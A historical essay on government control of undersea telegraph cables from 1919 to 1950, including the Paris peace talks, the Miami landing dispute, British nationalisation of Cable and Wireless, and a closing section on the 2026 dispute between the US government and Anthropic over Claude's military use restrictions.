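By then almost nobody wanted federal control to continue. In May Vail and the head of the independent companies' association asked Congress to return the telephones. Union leaders told the House committee that they could bargain better with private owners, and state regulators wanted their power over rates back. Aswell, who had sponsored the resolution, apologised for it. On 11 July Wilson signed a law ending federal control. The newspaper report *Tonight Sees End of Government Control of Telegraph and Telephone Lines* records the handover at midnight on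 31 July. Burleson's telephone and telegraph rates could stay in force for up to four more months.

Janson and Yoo attribute the return mainly to politics. Supporters had promised that control would be temporary, which made it hard to justify after the war. Burleson then lost his allies one by one, because consumers resented the higher rates, the unions resented how he treated them and regulators resented being pushed aside. This account fits the evidence well.

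They also draw a broader lesson, that governments are badly placed to run industries in which technology changes quickly and growth needs a lot of capital. The evidence from 1918 and 1919 is much weaker for this lesson, because the government barely ran the telephones. Nathan Kingsbury, a vice-president of AT&T, told Congress that Burleson had not interfered in the company's operations, and that the government lost money because rates had not risen as quickly as wages and the price of materials. One year was also too short to test how well a public owner would invest.

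The Federal Communications Commission, reviewing the same year, blamed the contract. AT&T's own officers had managed the system throughout, and the government had guaranteed the company's costs and dividends, so the Treasury had to cover any loss. Burleson could reduce the loss only by raising rates, which AT&T had been asking the states to do for years. According to the commission, AT&T's lawyers also prepared the government's defence of the new rates. Once the Supreme Court had upheld them, Vail stepped up a campaign to get the telephones back, with a bill that would have kept those rates in force for a year.

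The commission was investigating AT&T's power at the time, and its staff admitted that their documents were incomplete. Its explanation also leaves out the unions and the regulators, who had their own reasons for wanting government control to end. But it better explains the Treasury's $13 million loss, which it traces to the contract. Congress would not let the arrangement continue because of the politics that Janson and Yoo describe.

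Neither explanation accounts for the return of the cables. Burleson gave them back three months before the land lines, although they had covered their costs under government control, and he needed no new law to do so. His reasons for releasing them first are unclear. The appeal before the Supreme Court may have played a part, since returning the cables removed the risk that the government would lose it.

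## 1919 to 1950: captured cables, landing licences and peacetime nationalisation

Burleson returned the American cables to their owners in the spring of 1919, while the leaders of the victorious countries argued in Paris over Germany's. Britain, France and Japan had cut or seized most of the German network during the war. They were using parts of it and expected to keep them.

### Germany's cables at the peace conference

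In March 1919 the leading powers adopted a resolution by Arthur Balfour, the British foreign secretary. It let Germany repair its cut cables, or replace the parts the Allies had taken, at its own expense. The Americans accepted it without realising what Balfour meant by it. The minutes of a meeting on 1 May, in the State Department's *Secretary's Notes of a Conversation Held in M. Pichon's Room* (1919), record the argument that followed.

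Balfour asked the others to imagine a German cable running from A through B to C. In his example, an Allied ship had cut the cable at B during the war and joined the section from A to B to a new line ending at D. He held that the Allies now owned everything from A to D, and that Germany would have to lay a new cable from A to B if it wanted to reach C again.

President Wilson had thought that Germany could attach a new branch at B and share the main stretch, but Balfour said that two systems could not in practice share a cable. Wilson admitted that he had agreed to the resolution without knowing the technical details. On Balfour's reading, Germany would get back only the short abandoned ends of its Atlantic line and would have to lay some 3,000 miles of new cable to use them.

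Wilson did not want to rebuild the German network, but he objected that many countries had fought the war and only three would get the cables. He also worried about Yap, a small Pacific island that Japan had occupied, where German cables from Guam, Shanghai and the Dutch East Indies met. He proposed that the victors hold all the cables as trustees and move a line only by unanimous decision.

The countries that held the cables resisted. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, said that the right to take a cable was as strong as the right to capture a ship, though he conceded that nobody had captured cables in earlier wars. Britain had already spent more than £400,000 adapting the German lines. Sir Robert Borden, the Canadian prime minister, refused to give up the one that now landed at Halifax. His government planned to make it state property and connect it to the public telegraph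 lines on land, hoping to lower prices.

Baron Makino of Japan argued that the company whose cables his government had taken was part of the German political system and not a business. His proof was that it had a capital of 15 million marks and received a subsidy of 1.5 million marks a year from Berlin. Wilson suggested instead that the line had lost money because it was cut off from the general network. By Makino's reasoning, British companies would also have counted as political, since Britain had subsidised the West African cable partly for its strategic value. Still, his argument shows how a subsidy accepted in peacetime could later count against a private owner.

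The council asked Wilson to draft a plan for trustees, but the treaty's list of cables does not mention trustees. Under the terms in the State Department's *Annex VII*, Germany gave up fifteen cables or parts of cables, on behalf of itself and its citizens, to the main Allied powers jointly. The treaty did not divide the cables among those powers.

The powers credited Germany with the original cost, less depreciation, of the cables that had been privately owned, but gave it nothing for those the state had owned. The credit came to 53,194,919.40 gold marks (about £2.6 million at the pre-war exchange rate), or about 0.04% of the 132 billion gold marks that the Allies demanded in reparations in 1921. It reduced the German state's debt, so the powers paid the shareholders nothing.

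### Dividing the cables among the victors

The countries that already held Germany's cables kept them. *The German Submarine Cables and United States Diplomacy, 1914-1927* (1967), a master's thesis, traces this to an American concession that let Britain, France and Japan keep the cables for the time being, which gave them no reason to agree to international control later. The thesis also argues that American delegates were pursuing national interests behind their statements of principle.

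The five main powers met in Washington in October 1920 to decide what to do with the captured German cables. By December, Japan, France and Britain were refusing to give up the lines they held, according to the newspaper report *German-Owned Cables* (1920). In March 1921 the conference provisionally gave the United States the cables from Guam to Yap and from Brest to New York, and gave Japan the other two lines from Yap. *A Tentative Agreement*, another press report, said the deal still needed France's assent. A year later an American delegate proposed sharing the value of the Atlantic cables equally among the United States, Britain, France and Italy. In *The Secretary of State to the French Ambassador (Jusserand)*, Secretary of State Hughes was still asking for France's view of this plan.

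The United States did better by negotiating with Japan alone. According to *The Treaty as to Yap and the Mandated North Pacific Islands* (Gregory, 1922), Americans gained equal rights to land and operate cables at Yap, without licences, taxes or censorship. Japan also promised never to expropriate American property there. The Senate approved the treaty by 67 votes to 22.

By 1927 most of these lines were idle. The notes to Annex VII describe how they were used after the powers reached an understanding that November.

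| Former German line | Holder or operator | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Brest to the Azores and New York | French Cable Company | Working |
| Constantinople to Constanza, in Romania | Turkish and Romanian governments | Working |
| Monrovia to Pernambuco, in Brazil | France | Unrepaired |
| Yap to Guam | United States | Idle |
| Yap to Shanghai | Japan | Idle |
| Yap to Menado, in the Dutch East Indies | Netherlands | Idle |

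The understanding probably covered only who could use each line, since an editorial note to the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the British Ambassador (Howard)* records that the governments never adopted any proposal for allocating the cables. Because of this delay, the Netherlands, a neutral country, still had no settled title to a cable eight years after the treaty. The company that owned the Yap lines had been partly Dutch, and the Netherlands asked for either the Menado cable or 2,388,671 gold marks. In July 1927 France rejected the payment and offered only to hand over the cable, on condition that Germany agreed not to receive credit for it.

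### The Navy stops a cable at Miami

The United States was asking its allies to share their cables while trying to keep a new one from landing on its own coast. Western Union had agreed with the Western Telegraph Company, a British firm in the Eastern group, to build a route to South America. The British firm would lay a cable from Brazil to Barbados, and Western Union would continue it to Miami. Brazil had given the British firm a monopoly that kept American companies from laying their own direct cable from the United States.

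Wilson refused to license the landing. His officials objected to connecting with a foreign monopoly, wanted to wait for the Washington conference, and distrusted the British operators. *Colonia vs the U.S. Navy*, an account by the Cornish cable museum PK Porthcurno, quotes a July 1920 letter in which Secretary of State Bainbridge Colby told Wilson that American businesses complained of delayed messages and believed the company had revealed their contents to help British interests.

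Western Union went ahead anyway and chartered the British cable ship *Colonia*. The Navy sent four destroyers to the Florida coast, authorised to use force. The British embassy wanted to avoid a clash and ordered the ship by radio to suspend work, and the British vice-consul in Miami went aboard and told the captain to anchor outside American waters. But an American admiral pointed out that the Navy could not stop anyone from laying cable on the high seas. *Colonia* left the end of the cable on a buoy just over three miles offshore and laid the rest to Barbados. History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications gives the length of the whole line as 1,638 nautical miles.

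The company then tried to get round the ban in two ways. In late August 1920 it began work on a short cable between Miami and Miami Beach, under a War Department permit for inland waters. It said it needed this line for its Key West traffic whatever happened to the Barbados cable, but the Navy stopped the work. It also proposed to splice the Barbados line into one of its three existing cables between Key West and Cuba, so that messages could reach Brazil without a new landing in Florida. The president revoked the permit for one of the Key West cables and offered a new permit covering all three, which Western Union refused.

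On 5 March 1921, the day after Warren Harding succeeded Wilson, the dispute came closest to violence. *U.S. Sub Chaser Fires Shot at Cable Ship*, a press report from Miami, describes a naval vessel firing across the bow of Western Union's ship *Robert C. Clowry* and arresting the crew, whom the Navy apparently released that night. Newcomb Carlton, the company's president, said the ship was only testing the cable. The museum quotes a similar newspaper story about *Colonia* and treats it as exaggerated. The original report probably described the *Clowry* incident, which happened seven months after *Colonia*'s visit. If the Miami report is right that the *Clowry* was four miles out, the Navy had done on the high seas what its own admiral had said it could not do.

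### Could the president act without Congress?

The government had asked a federal court in New York to forbid the landing and the Key West connection. Both sides agreed before Judge Augustus Hand that Congress could regulate cable landings, but the government could point to no law that let the president forbid them. When another judge upheld Wilson's seizure of the cables in 1919, the president had been given that power by a resolution of Congress.

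Hand (1921) refused the injunction in *United States v. Western Union Telegraph Co*. He said that a president could enforce laws Congress had passed and could repel a hostile landing, judging the danger for himself. But nobody had suggested that Western Union was hostile. The government argued that control of cables would be useful in war, but Hand thought this was not enough. He asked why a president who could stop a cable without a law could not also ban imports of opium, silk or steel whenever he thought them harmful.

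He also read his cousin's 1919 decision narrowly, as showing that Congress could let the president decide when to seize cables, but not that the president could seize them without Congress, even in wartime. Hand left open a possible exception for cables inside an area of military operations.

The appeals court agreed. Presidents had long claimed power over cable landings, but in *United States v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1921) the Second Circuit found that they had not used it regularly enough to make it law. Congress had authorised some cables and presidents others, and companies had landed some without a permit. Even the law-journal note *Landing and Operation of Submarine Cables in the United States*, which treats presidential control as long-settled policy, concedes that some official rulings departed from it. The judges dismissed the case quickly so that the Supreme Court could hear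 it before its summer recess.

Congress acted first. Charles Evans Hughes, now secretary of state, had argued for Commercial Cable against Burleson's seizure in 1919. According to the Dominion's *Foreign Cables* (1921), he told a House committee that Western Union's lawsuit against the government had created "an emergency of unusual importance". The government feared that rich foreign cable companies would crush American competition.

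In *An Act Relating to the landing and operation of submarine cables*, approved on 27 May 1921, Congress forbade anyone to land or operate a cable connecting the United States with a foreign country without a written licence from the president. He could refuse or revoke a licence if doing so would help American companies win landing rights abroad, protect American interests or promote national security. He could also set conditions to ensure fair prices and service, but could not give any company exclusive landing rights. The Supreme Court later reversed the lower courts' judgment with the consent of both sides, so it again avoided ruling on the president's power over cables.

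Hughes used the new licence as a bargaining tool. In July 1922, in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Harvey)*, he explained that Western Union could land its cable once the British company had effectively given up its monopolies on the east coast of South America. All America Cables, an American firm, had to give up similar monopolies on the west coast. The waivers needed the consent of the South American governments, and he was still waiting for Argentina's. Both companies renounced their exclusive rights, the dispute ended that year, and Western Union connected its cable. The waivers explain the timing of that outcome better than the court rulings, which the museum credits, because Hughes was still withholding the licence more than a year after the appeals court had ruled for Western Union.

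The 1921 law is still in force. Congress' February 2020 compilation, *Act of May 27, 1921*, includes the president's power to stop an unlicensed landing. Licensing gave the US government lasting influence over who could connect to the country, at almost no public cost, while the companies continued to own and run the cables.

American companies remained nervous about public ownership in the 1920s. The Washington conference had also discussed a new international body to regulate telegraphs, telephones, cables and radio together. The historian Richard John shows in *When Techno-Diplomacy Failed* that telegraph and cable executives saw this body as a step towards nationalisation, partly because Burleson supported it. Cable companies also had reason to worry because, as John notes, they had accepted in their landing agreements that Congress could buy them out at an agreed valuation. Congress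 never used that right, and the United States did not join the proposed body.

### Radio undercuts the British cable companies

In Britain, the threat to the cable companies came from a government-owned competitor. In 1910 the Marconi company had proposed a chain of radio stations across the empire. After a political scandal, the war and years of indecision, an official committee recommended in 1924 that the Post Office run a chain of powerful long-wave stations, at an estimated cost of £500,000. The committee did not know that Marconi had experimented with short waves the year before. A short-wave station was much cheaper to build, and its aerial could concentrate the signal into a narrow beam towards one distant receiver.

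The government took the risk on the newer technology. In August 1924 Parliament approved a contract for Marconi to build "beam" wireless stations for the Post Office, to communicate with Canada, Australia, South Africa and India. From the opening of the service until March 1929, the stations took in £813,100 and cost £538,850 to run, a surplus of £274,250. Cable companies had to maintain thousands of miles of wire on the seabed to serve the same customers.

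Delegates from Britain, the self-governing dominions, India and the colonies met in London in January 1928 and concluded that the cable companies could not survive open competition with the beam stations. But they thought the cables were still worth keeping for commerce and defence. Radio messages were easier to intercept, as Wilson had pointed out in Paris when he explained why cables still mattered.

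The conference chose a merger, because leaving the companies to fail would have risked losing the cables and buying them would have cost a great deal. The Eastern companies and Marconi would form a single private business with a near-monopoly on the empire's overseas messages, overseen by an Imperial Advisory Committee. The new business would buy the government-owned cables in the Pacific, Atlantic and West Indies, and rent the beam stations from the Post Office for £250,000 a year for 25 years. The annual rent was almost as much as the stations' total surplus up to March 1929.

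Parliament passed the necessary act, and the merged companies began work in April 1929 under a holding company named Cable and Wireless. The operating company took the same name in 1934. Britain and its partners sold the merged business the Pacific cable, which they had built in 1902 because they did not trust its predecessor, a private monopoly, to run the route. The sale also included one of the captured German Atlantic cables, which the Post Office had run since 1917.

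The business still struggled after the merger. The Depression reduced traffic, cheap airmail competed for messages, and an American rival, the International Telephone and Telegraph Corporation, was growing. Cable and Wireless earned less than its planners had forecast, paid low dividends and could not cut its prices as far as they had hoped. In 1938 Parliament approved a rescue in which the government transferred the beam stations to the company in return for 2.6 million of its 30 million shares, almost 9 per cent.

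### Why Britain nationalised Cable and Wireless in 1947

Cable and Wireless stayed private throughout the Second World War. Britain cut Germany's Atlantic cables again in 1939 and Italian cables in 1940, and the company sent staff in army uniform to support several campaigns. The Labour Party won the general election of July 1945 and announced that it would nationalise the company. The state took full ownership in 1947 and paid the other shareholders for their shares.

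The Post Office absorbed the company's British operations, while Cable and Wireless continued abroad as a government-owned company. In 1981, after 34 years of state ownership, a Conservative government began selling it back to private investors. Even this transfer of ownership was reversible, though the company never regained its old position.

Commercial weakness alone cannot explain the takeover. When the company's predecessors were in trouble in 1928, a Conservative government responded by creating a stronger private monopoly, and in 1938 another government took a small shareholding. Weakness was not necessary for nationalisation either, since the inland telegraph companies that Britain bought in 1870 had been profitable.

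Labour's election victory in 1945 was the more direct cause of nationalisation. The government nationalised coal, the railways and electricity in the same few years, so Cable and Wireless was one part of a general programme. The company's decline still made nationalisation easier. By 1947 the state had been its competitor, landlord, supervisor and shareholder, and the Post Office had run long-distance radio profitably. Low dividends probably also weakened the shareholders' case for a high price, though no direct evidence shows that ministers were waiting for the price to fall.

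Censorship had given Britain most of what it needed from the cables in wartime, and changing managers during a war risked disrupting a service that the armed forces needed every day. Ownership offered control over prices, investment and profits for decades, which were peacetime concerns. In 1919, Borden had wanted the Halifax cable in public hands for that reason.

This explanation fits Britain better than the United States, which took temporary possession of its cables in 1918 although it already censored them.

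### Emergency powers that stayed on the books

The American wartime resolution of 1918 had expired by the time Congress wrote a permanent law for telephones, telegraphs and radio, the Communications Act of 1934. Section 606 of that act let the president order carriers, during a war, to send messages essential to national defence before any others. A carrier could not be punished for obeying. The section gave him much stronger powers over radio stations, including the power to close them or put them under a government department.

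Eleven days after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce recommended extending these stronger powers to wires, which included submarine cables. Its report, *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941), described the proposal as substantially the same power that the President already had over radio, although the proposed terms were narrower.

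| | Radio stations | Wires and cables |
|---|---|---|
| When the power begins | When the president proclaims a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency, or to preserve neutrality | When the president proclaims a war or a threat of war |
| When it ends | When the president chooses | Six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if both houses of Congress so resolve |
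| What the president may do | Suspend regulations, close stations, remove equipment, or let a government department use or control them | The same |
| What owners receive | Just compensation, with 75 per cent paid at once if they dispute the amount and a right to sue for more | The same |

The committee gave practical reasons for the change. Radio and cable circuits often formed parts of the same route and could replace each other, so controlling only one would leave gaps. The country also had several thousand independent telephone companies, as well as businesses that ran private lines for their own use, and in an emergency the military might need a particular line too quickly to negotiate a contract with its owner.

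The committee said it neither doubted the large companies' willingness to cooperate nor approved of government ownership. It said that no agency planned to take over communications in general and that the president needed the power only for "particular instances".

The bill's wording did not limit the president to particular instances, however. He could suspend the rules for "any or all facilities" and take control of many of them, one after another or all at once. He could do so if he "deems it necessary", almost the same words that Learned Hand had read in 1919 as leaving the decision entirely to the president. The bill also copied the 1918 clause on the states' "lawful police regulations", which had failed to protect state control of telephone rates.

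Congress enacted the extension in January 1942, and section 606 is still law (47 U.S.C. § 606). One of its limits has probably lost its force, the provision that let Congress end control of the wires by a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a similar device because it bypassed the president's veto. Congress would now probably need to pass an ordinary law by a two-thirds vote in each house to end control of the cables early against a president's wishes.

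## When states took over the cables and when they stopped short

Licences and statutes gave governments emergency powers to take over private cables, but owners could not tell from these powers whether a government would use them. The table compares the main takeovers, in which a state came to own or run a private system, with cases in which a state chose a milder measure. It leaves out cables that governments built themselves and smaller transfers, such as the Channel cables that the British Post Office took over in 1890.

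| Date | State | Form of control | Legal basis | Stated reason | Who operated the system | Duration | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | Britain | Nationalisation of inland telegraphs | Acts of 1868 and 1869 | Cheaper service in more places | Post Office | Lasting | About £8 million |
| 1870s to 1881 | China | Transfer of city telegraphs built by a Danish company | Negotiated settlement | Company had no permission for the lines | State telegraph administration | Lasting | Approval of the company's sea cables |
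| 1898 | United States | Censorship, with nominal possession | Statute of uncertain scope; companies' written promises | War with Spain | Companies | During the war | None known |
| 1902 | France | Purchase of the South American Cable Company | Sale by its British owners | More independent communications | French post and telegraph authority | Lasting | Purchase price |
| 1902 | Britain | None; a committee rejected buying the ocean cables | None needed | Preference for private enterprise | Companies | Private until 1947 | None due |
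| 1914 | Britain | Censorship | Britain cited international agreements | War with Germany | Companies | During the war | Some refunds to senders |
| 1914 | Britain and its allies | Capture of German cables | Laws of war, then the peace treaty | Cutting off the enemy | The captors | Lasting | Credit against reparations; nothing to shareholders |
| July 1918 | United States | Temporary possession of land telegraphs and telephones | Joint resolution of Congress | Security and a threatened strike | Companies' own managers | One year | Guarantee of AT&T's costs and dividends |
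| November 1918 | United States | Temporary possession of ocean cables | Same resolution | Security, then the peace talks | Companies' managers, then Western Union's president | Under six months | The cables' own revenues |
| 1920 to 1922 | United States | Refusal of a cable landing at Miami | No statute until 1921 | Foreign monopoly | Western Union | About two years | None |
| 1929 | Britain | Merger into one private company | Act of Parliament | Keeping cables for trade and defence | Private company with official advisers | 18 years | Company bought the state's cables and rented its radio stations |
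| 1947 | Britain | Nationalisation of Cable and Wireless | Act of Parliament | Labour's programme of public ownership | Post Office at home, Cable and Wireless abroad | 34 years | Payment for shares |

In 1870 the Danish Great Northern company broke its licence by bringing a cable into Shanghai at night, with help from the French military, after agreeing to keep the end offshore. It then built telegraph lines inside Shanghai and Xiamen. By 1873 China's foreign office was threatening to close the lines or take them over. According to Winseck and Pike, the two sides then reached a settlement in which the company gave up its lines on land and Beijing approved its cables. The government built a national telegraph system from the lines, and in 1887 its telegraph administration joined the cartel that controlled Asian cable traffic.

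### Six possible conditions for a takeover

Six conditions might explain why a state took over a system: war or the fear of it, a law passed beforehand, jurisdiction over the owner, the lack of a milder option, officials who already wanted public ownership, and a company in financial trouble. None was enough to produce a takeover, and three (war, the lack of a milder option and financial trouble) were not necessary either.

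The best evidence that war led states to take over private networks is the American seizure of the land lines, which Congress approved only as a wartime measure. Yet Britain needed its cables urgently in 1914 and only censored them. The United States took over its ocean cables five days after the armistice, and the British and French purchases all came in peacetime. But war reliably brought censorship. The United States in 1898 and 1917, and Britain in 1899 and 1914, began censoring private cables within months of going to war.

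A law passed beforehand mattered more. Each British and American takeover in the table rested on a statute that the legislature had passed for that purpose within the previous two years. When President Wilson tried to block a cable landing in 1920 without a statute, the courts ruled against him. But in 1914 Britain did not use its older emergency clauses, which required it to compensate owners. Legislatures seem to have passed new laws when governments had already decided to act, so the laws explain little about why governments made that decision.

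To take over a cable system, a state also needed some legal authority over it, though not necessarily over its owner. The American proclamation of November 1918 relied on authority over the owners, since it covered cables run by companies formed under American law. China had no authority over Great Northern's directors in Denmark, but it governed the cities where the wires ran. Britain had full authority over the Eastern group, which owned the largest cable network in the world, but left it in private hands for decades.

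Companies could also claim whichever nationality suited them. According to Winseck and Pike, the Commercial Cable Company won British subsidies for two subsidiaries registered in London, then described itself as entirely American when it asked Congress to let it lay the Pacific cable.

A government might take over a network because milder measures have failed. Harris explains Britain's purchase of the inland telegraphs as a response to failed regulation. Müller adds that the purchase allowed Britain to join the International Telegraph Union, which European governments founded in 1865 to set common rules. The union admitted only countries whose governments controlled their land lines.

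Britain had just as little control over the price of ocean telegrams, but it did not buy the companies. In 1877 Patey, a senior Post Office official, proposed a general cut in international rates and said he would not let the cable companies' dividends stand in the way. James Anderson of the Eastern group answered that governments would lose £579,382 a year in revenue, and reminded him that 30,000 shareholders had put £22 million into British cables. Patey dropped the plan and agreed to support higher rates outside Europe. When the union met in London in 1879, 30 of the 68 delegates came from the cable companies. The company delegates could not vote, but Müller thinks their numbers alone gave them influence.

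In 1918 the United States took over its cables, although the Navy was already censoring them. The Army had also learned how much it could get from private companies without taking their networks. John and Laborie (2019) report in *'Circuits of Victory'* that AT&T's Bell system and its rivals supplied almost a third of the personnel of the Signal Corps, the Army's communications branch. Bell managers put on uniforms and built a telephone network in France while keeping their company jobs. John and Laborie think this success helped to discredit government ownership after the war.

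Officials who already wanted public ownership led the clearest takeovers. Albert Burleson had argued for it in 1913, five years before he took control of the American wires, and the Labour government of 1945 had a general programme of nationalisation. But wanting public ownership was not enough, since Burleson made no progress until the war gave Congress a reason to act.

In Britain the MP Henniker Heaton campaigned for cheaper telegrams for more than twenty years. He wanted the government to buy the cable companies at market value, which he expected to halve rates. But he never ran a government department, and a committee under Arthur Balfour had rejected purchase and subsidies in 1902. Müller quotes the head of a royal commission on telegraph rates, who called Heaton's plan for penny cables "visionary". The state-owned Pacific cable did not help his case, since it lost between $235,000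 and $435,000 a year until 1914.

This condition is also partly circular, because a state is unlikely to take over a network that none of its officials want. It helps explain a takeover only where there is evidence that officials wanted ownership before the crisis, as Burleson did.

Financial trouble is the weakest of the six. The best case for it is Cable and Wireless, which was paying low dividends before the state bought it in 1947. But its predecessors were in worse trouble twenty years earlier. According to Headrick, the Post Office's short-wave radio service took 65 per cent of the cable traffic to India and Australia within six months of opening. The Eastern group announced it would close, sell its cables and pay out its reserves to shareholders. The government responded with a private merger that used radio income to keep the cables going, at an estimated cost of $2.5 million a year.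 France abandoned its cables. By contrast, the inland companies that Britain bought in 1870 were profitable, and the American ocean cables covered their costs in 1918.

In the British and American takeovers, two of the conditions usually appeared together: officials already wanted the system, and a legislature gave them a new power to take it. In 1914 Britain had a war, legal powers and authority over the companies, but no minister seems to have pressed for possession. This explanation was drawn from these same cases, so they cannot test it.

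### The historians' dispute

Historians of the cables have mostly argued about the broader question of whether governments or companies shaped the network. In *Global Communications*, Tworek and John divide the literature into three traditions. One stresses the imperial aims of the great powers, another the business strategies of the cable companies, and a third the institutional rules under which the network grew. Tworek and John place their own work and Müller's in the third. On takeovers, though, Müller is closer to Winseck and Pike than to the historians of empire.

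Winseck and Pike name two works as the classics on imperial rivalry: Kennedy's *Imperial cable communications and strategy, 1870-1914* (1971) and Headrick's *The Invisible Weapon* (1992). Headrick treats telecommunications as a political technology that served peace in quiet times and became a weapon in war. If he is right, we would expect states to tighten their control as danger rises, especially over routes that matter to their navies and colonies. The cutting of German cables and the British censorship fit this pattern well. Headrick's view can also explain why Britain stopped at censorship, which already met its military needs. It does not explain why the United States took over its cables as the danger was receding, or why Britain nationalised Cable and Wireless in peacetime.

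Winseck and Pike think historians who take this approach read the hostility of the First World War back into earlier decades. They also object to assigning each company to the country where it was registered, because many had investors and directors from several countries. France, Germany and Portugal paid about $2.5 million towards the African lines of the British Eastern group in the late nineteenth century, so Britain's rivals helped fund the network they supposedly wanted to escape.

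Companies could also defy governments. When Britain tried to protect the established Atlantic cartel, a German company rejected its terms and joined a rival group led by Commercial Cable. If companies were this independent and this useful to governments, takeovers should be rare and state-owned cables should operate much like private ones. The French purchase of 1902 fits this pattern closely, because the company stayed in its cartel and kept separate British and French boards until the First World War.

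Müller gives national rivalry even less weight. Her article *The Transatlantic Telegraphs and the Class of 1866* (2010) traces the industry to a multinational circle of engineers, financiers and journalists who worked on the first Atlantic cables. In *Working the nation state* (2013), published as Simone Müller-Pohl, she criticises historians for assuming that the nation state must be the main unit of study. If governments preferred private companies as go-betweens at sea, as she argues, we would expect states to take over land lines and leave ocean cables alone. Britain in 1870, China, and the United States in July 1918 all took over land lines. The main exceptions are the American seizure of the ocean cables that November and the British nationalisation of 1947.

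The two sides are closer than this suggests. Winseck and Pike accept that imperial rivalry grew sharper from the 1890s, and their article ends in 1910, before the period that best supports Headrick. In *Submarine Telegraph Cables*, Headrick and Griset (2001) describe international telecommunications as both a business and a political enterprise, and trace Britain's early dominance to its industry, capital and shipping as well as its empire. Headrick also praised Müller's *Wiring the World* in the *American Historical Review*.

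Headrick's approach better explains wartime. Western Union had no influence over British censors in 1915, and Commercial Cable's foreign partners could not protect it from Burleson in 1918. Winseck and Pike better explain the decades of peace before 1914, when governments mostly worked through the companies.

Neither side explains very well why governments took over companies in their own countries, because those governments mostly had domestic aims and the historians have mainly studied relations between empires and international firms. The historians' work is more useful for explaining why governments left most ocean cables in private hands for so long.

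### Limits of the evidence

Twelve cases are too few to separate the effects of six conditions, and several are connected. The two American takeovers of 1918 took place under the same resolution and the same postmaster general. Ten of the twelve cases involve Britain or the United States, which had powerful cable companies at home and could bargain with foreign ones.

Weaker states had fewer choices. British officials gained effective control of Persia's whole telegraph system through a series of deals between 1868 and 1892, and Britain kept that control until 1925. Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Uruguay and Venezuela responded to foreign cable companies by expanding their own land telegraphs and opening their cable markets to competitors. Comparing more such countries might show that a state's bargaining power mattered more than war or law.

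Takeovers that governments considered and then dropped are harder to count. The Balfour committee left a report, but the public record does not show whether British ministers discussed a takeover in 1914. China's threat of 1873 is known because the diplomats who settled the dispute wrote about it. A company that gave way in private to avoid a seizure would look like a willing partner. The American cable presidents who promised to obey the Army in 1898, for example, may have feared losing their offices. In some of the cases where states stopped short, the threat of a takeover may therefore have been enough.

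Other industries could supply more cases. Janson and Yoo discuss Britain's nationalisation of its telephones in 1911 and the American takeover of railways and radio during the First World War. Tworek and John note that several governments took over telephone networks from multinational companies after the Second World War. But telephone and railway systems lay mostly within one country, so their owners lacked the protection cable companies gained from having one end of the line abroad.

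## 2026: the US government uses security powers against an AI company

Governments that wanted something from a private cable company usually subsidised it, censored it or took it over. In 2026, during a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, the US government used its powers mainly to limit who could use Claude. In March it shut the company out of military contracts, and in June it barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. It also threatened to make the company serve the military on the government's terms, but did not do so. That would have been closer to what the United States did to its cable companies in 1918.

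### What the Pentagon wanted

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail how the relationship broke down, relying mainly on undisputed facts. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By then defence staff were using Claude Gov, a version for national security work.

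Anthropic placed fewer restrictions on military users than on commercial ones, but its contract prohibited them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see what the military asked the model and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

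Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. He argued that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI could do with information about Americans, so a lawful use might collect far more than the user intended. He objected to autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job and a mistake could be grave. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

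The Pentagon held that the law should limit military operations and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over his department. Michael gave a more practical reason in a court declaration, saying that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time whenever it needed an exception to one of the limits. Commanders would not want an operation to depend on such a call.

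Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in military decisions beyond its usage policy. But the Pentagon objected to the policy itself. Thayer (2026) defends that view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Donald Trump. He argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a tool the military depends on.

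### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with his department, the department's partners or any other agency. He warned that the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

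The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require a company to accept an order for national defence and fill it before other customers' orders. The government pays for what it orders, and the Act protects the company from lawsuits by customers whose own orders are late as a result. Wilful refusal is a crime, with a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Congress gave the president a similar power over urgent telegrams in 1934. President Joe Biden applied the Act to AI in a 2023 executive order, but only to make developers report on the training of their largest models. Trump revoked that executive order in 2025.

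It is uncertain how much the Act could have compelled Anthropic to do. The government's easiest case would have been an order for Claude Gov as it already existed, because the two limits were contract terms and the Pentagon would only have needed a contract that left them out. But Commerce Department regulations allow a company to reject an order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, and the government could have answered that the phrase means things like prices and payment dates.

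The Pentagon would have had a weaker case if Claude itself had refused a task because of how Anthropic had trained it. A deployed model does not change, so to comply, Anthropic's staff would have had to train a new one. The same regulations allow a company to reject an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic had never offered a model trained to the Pentagon's specification.

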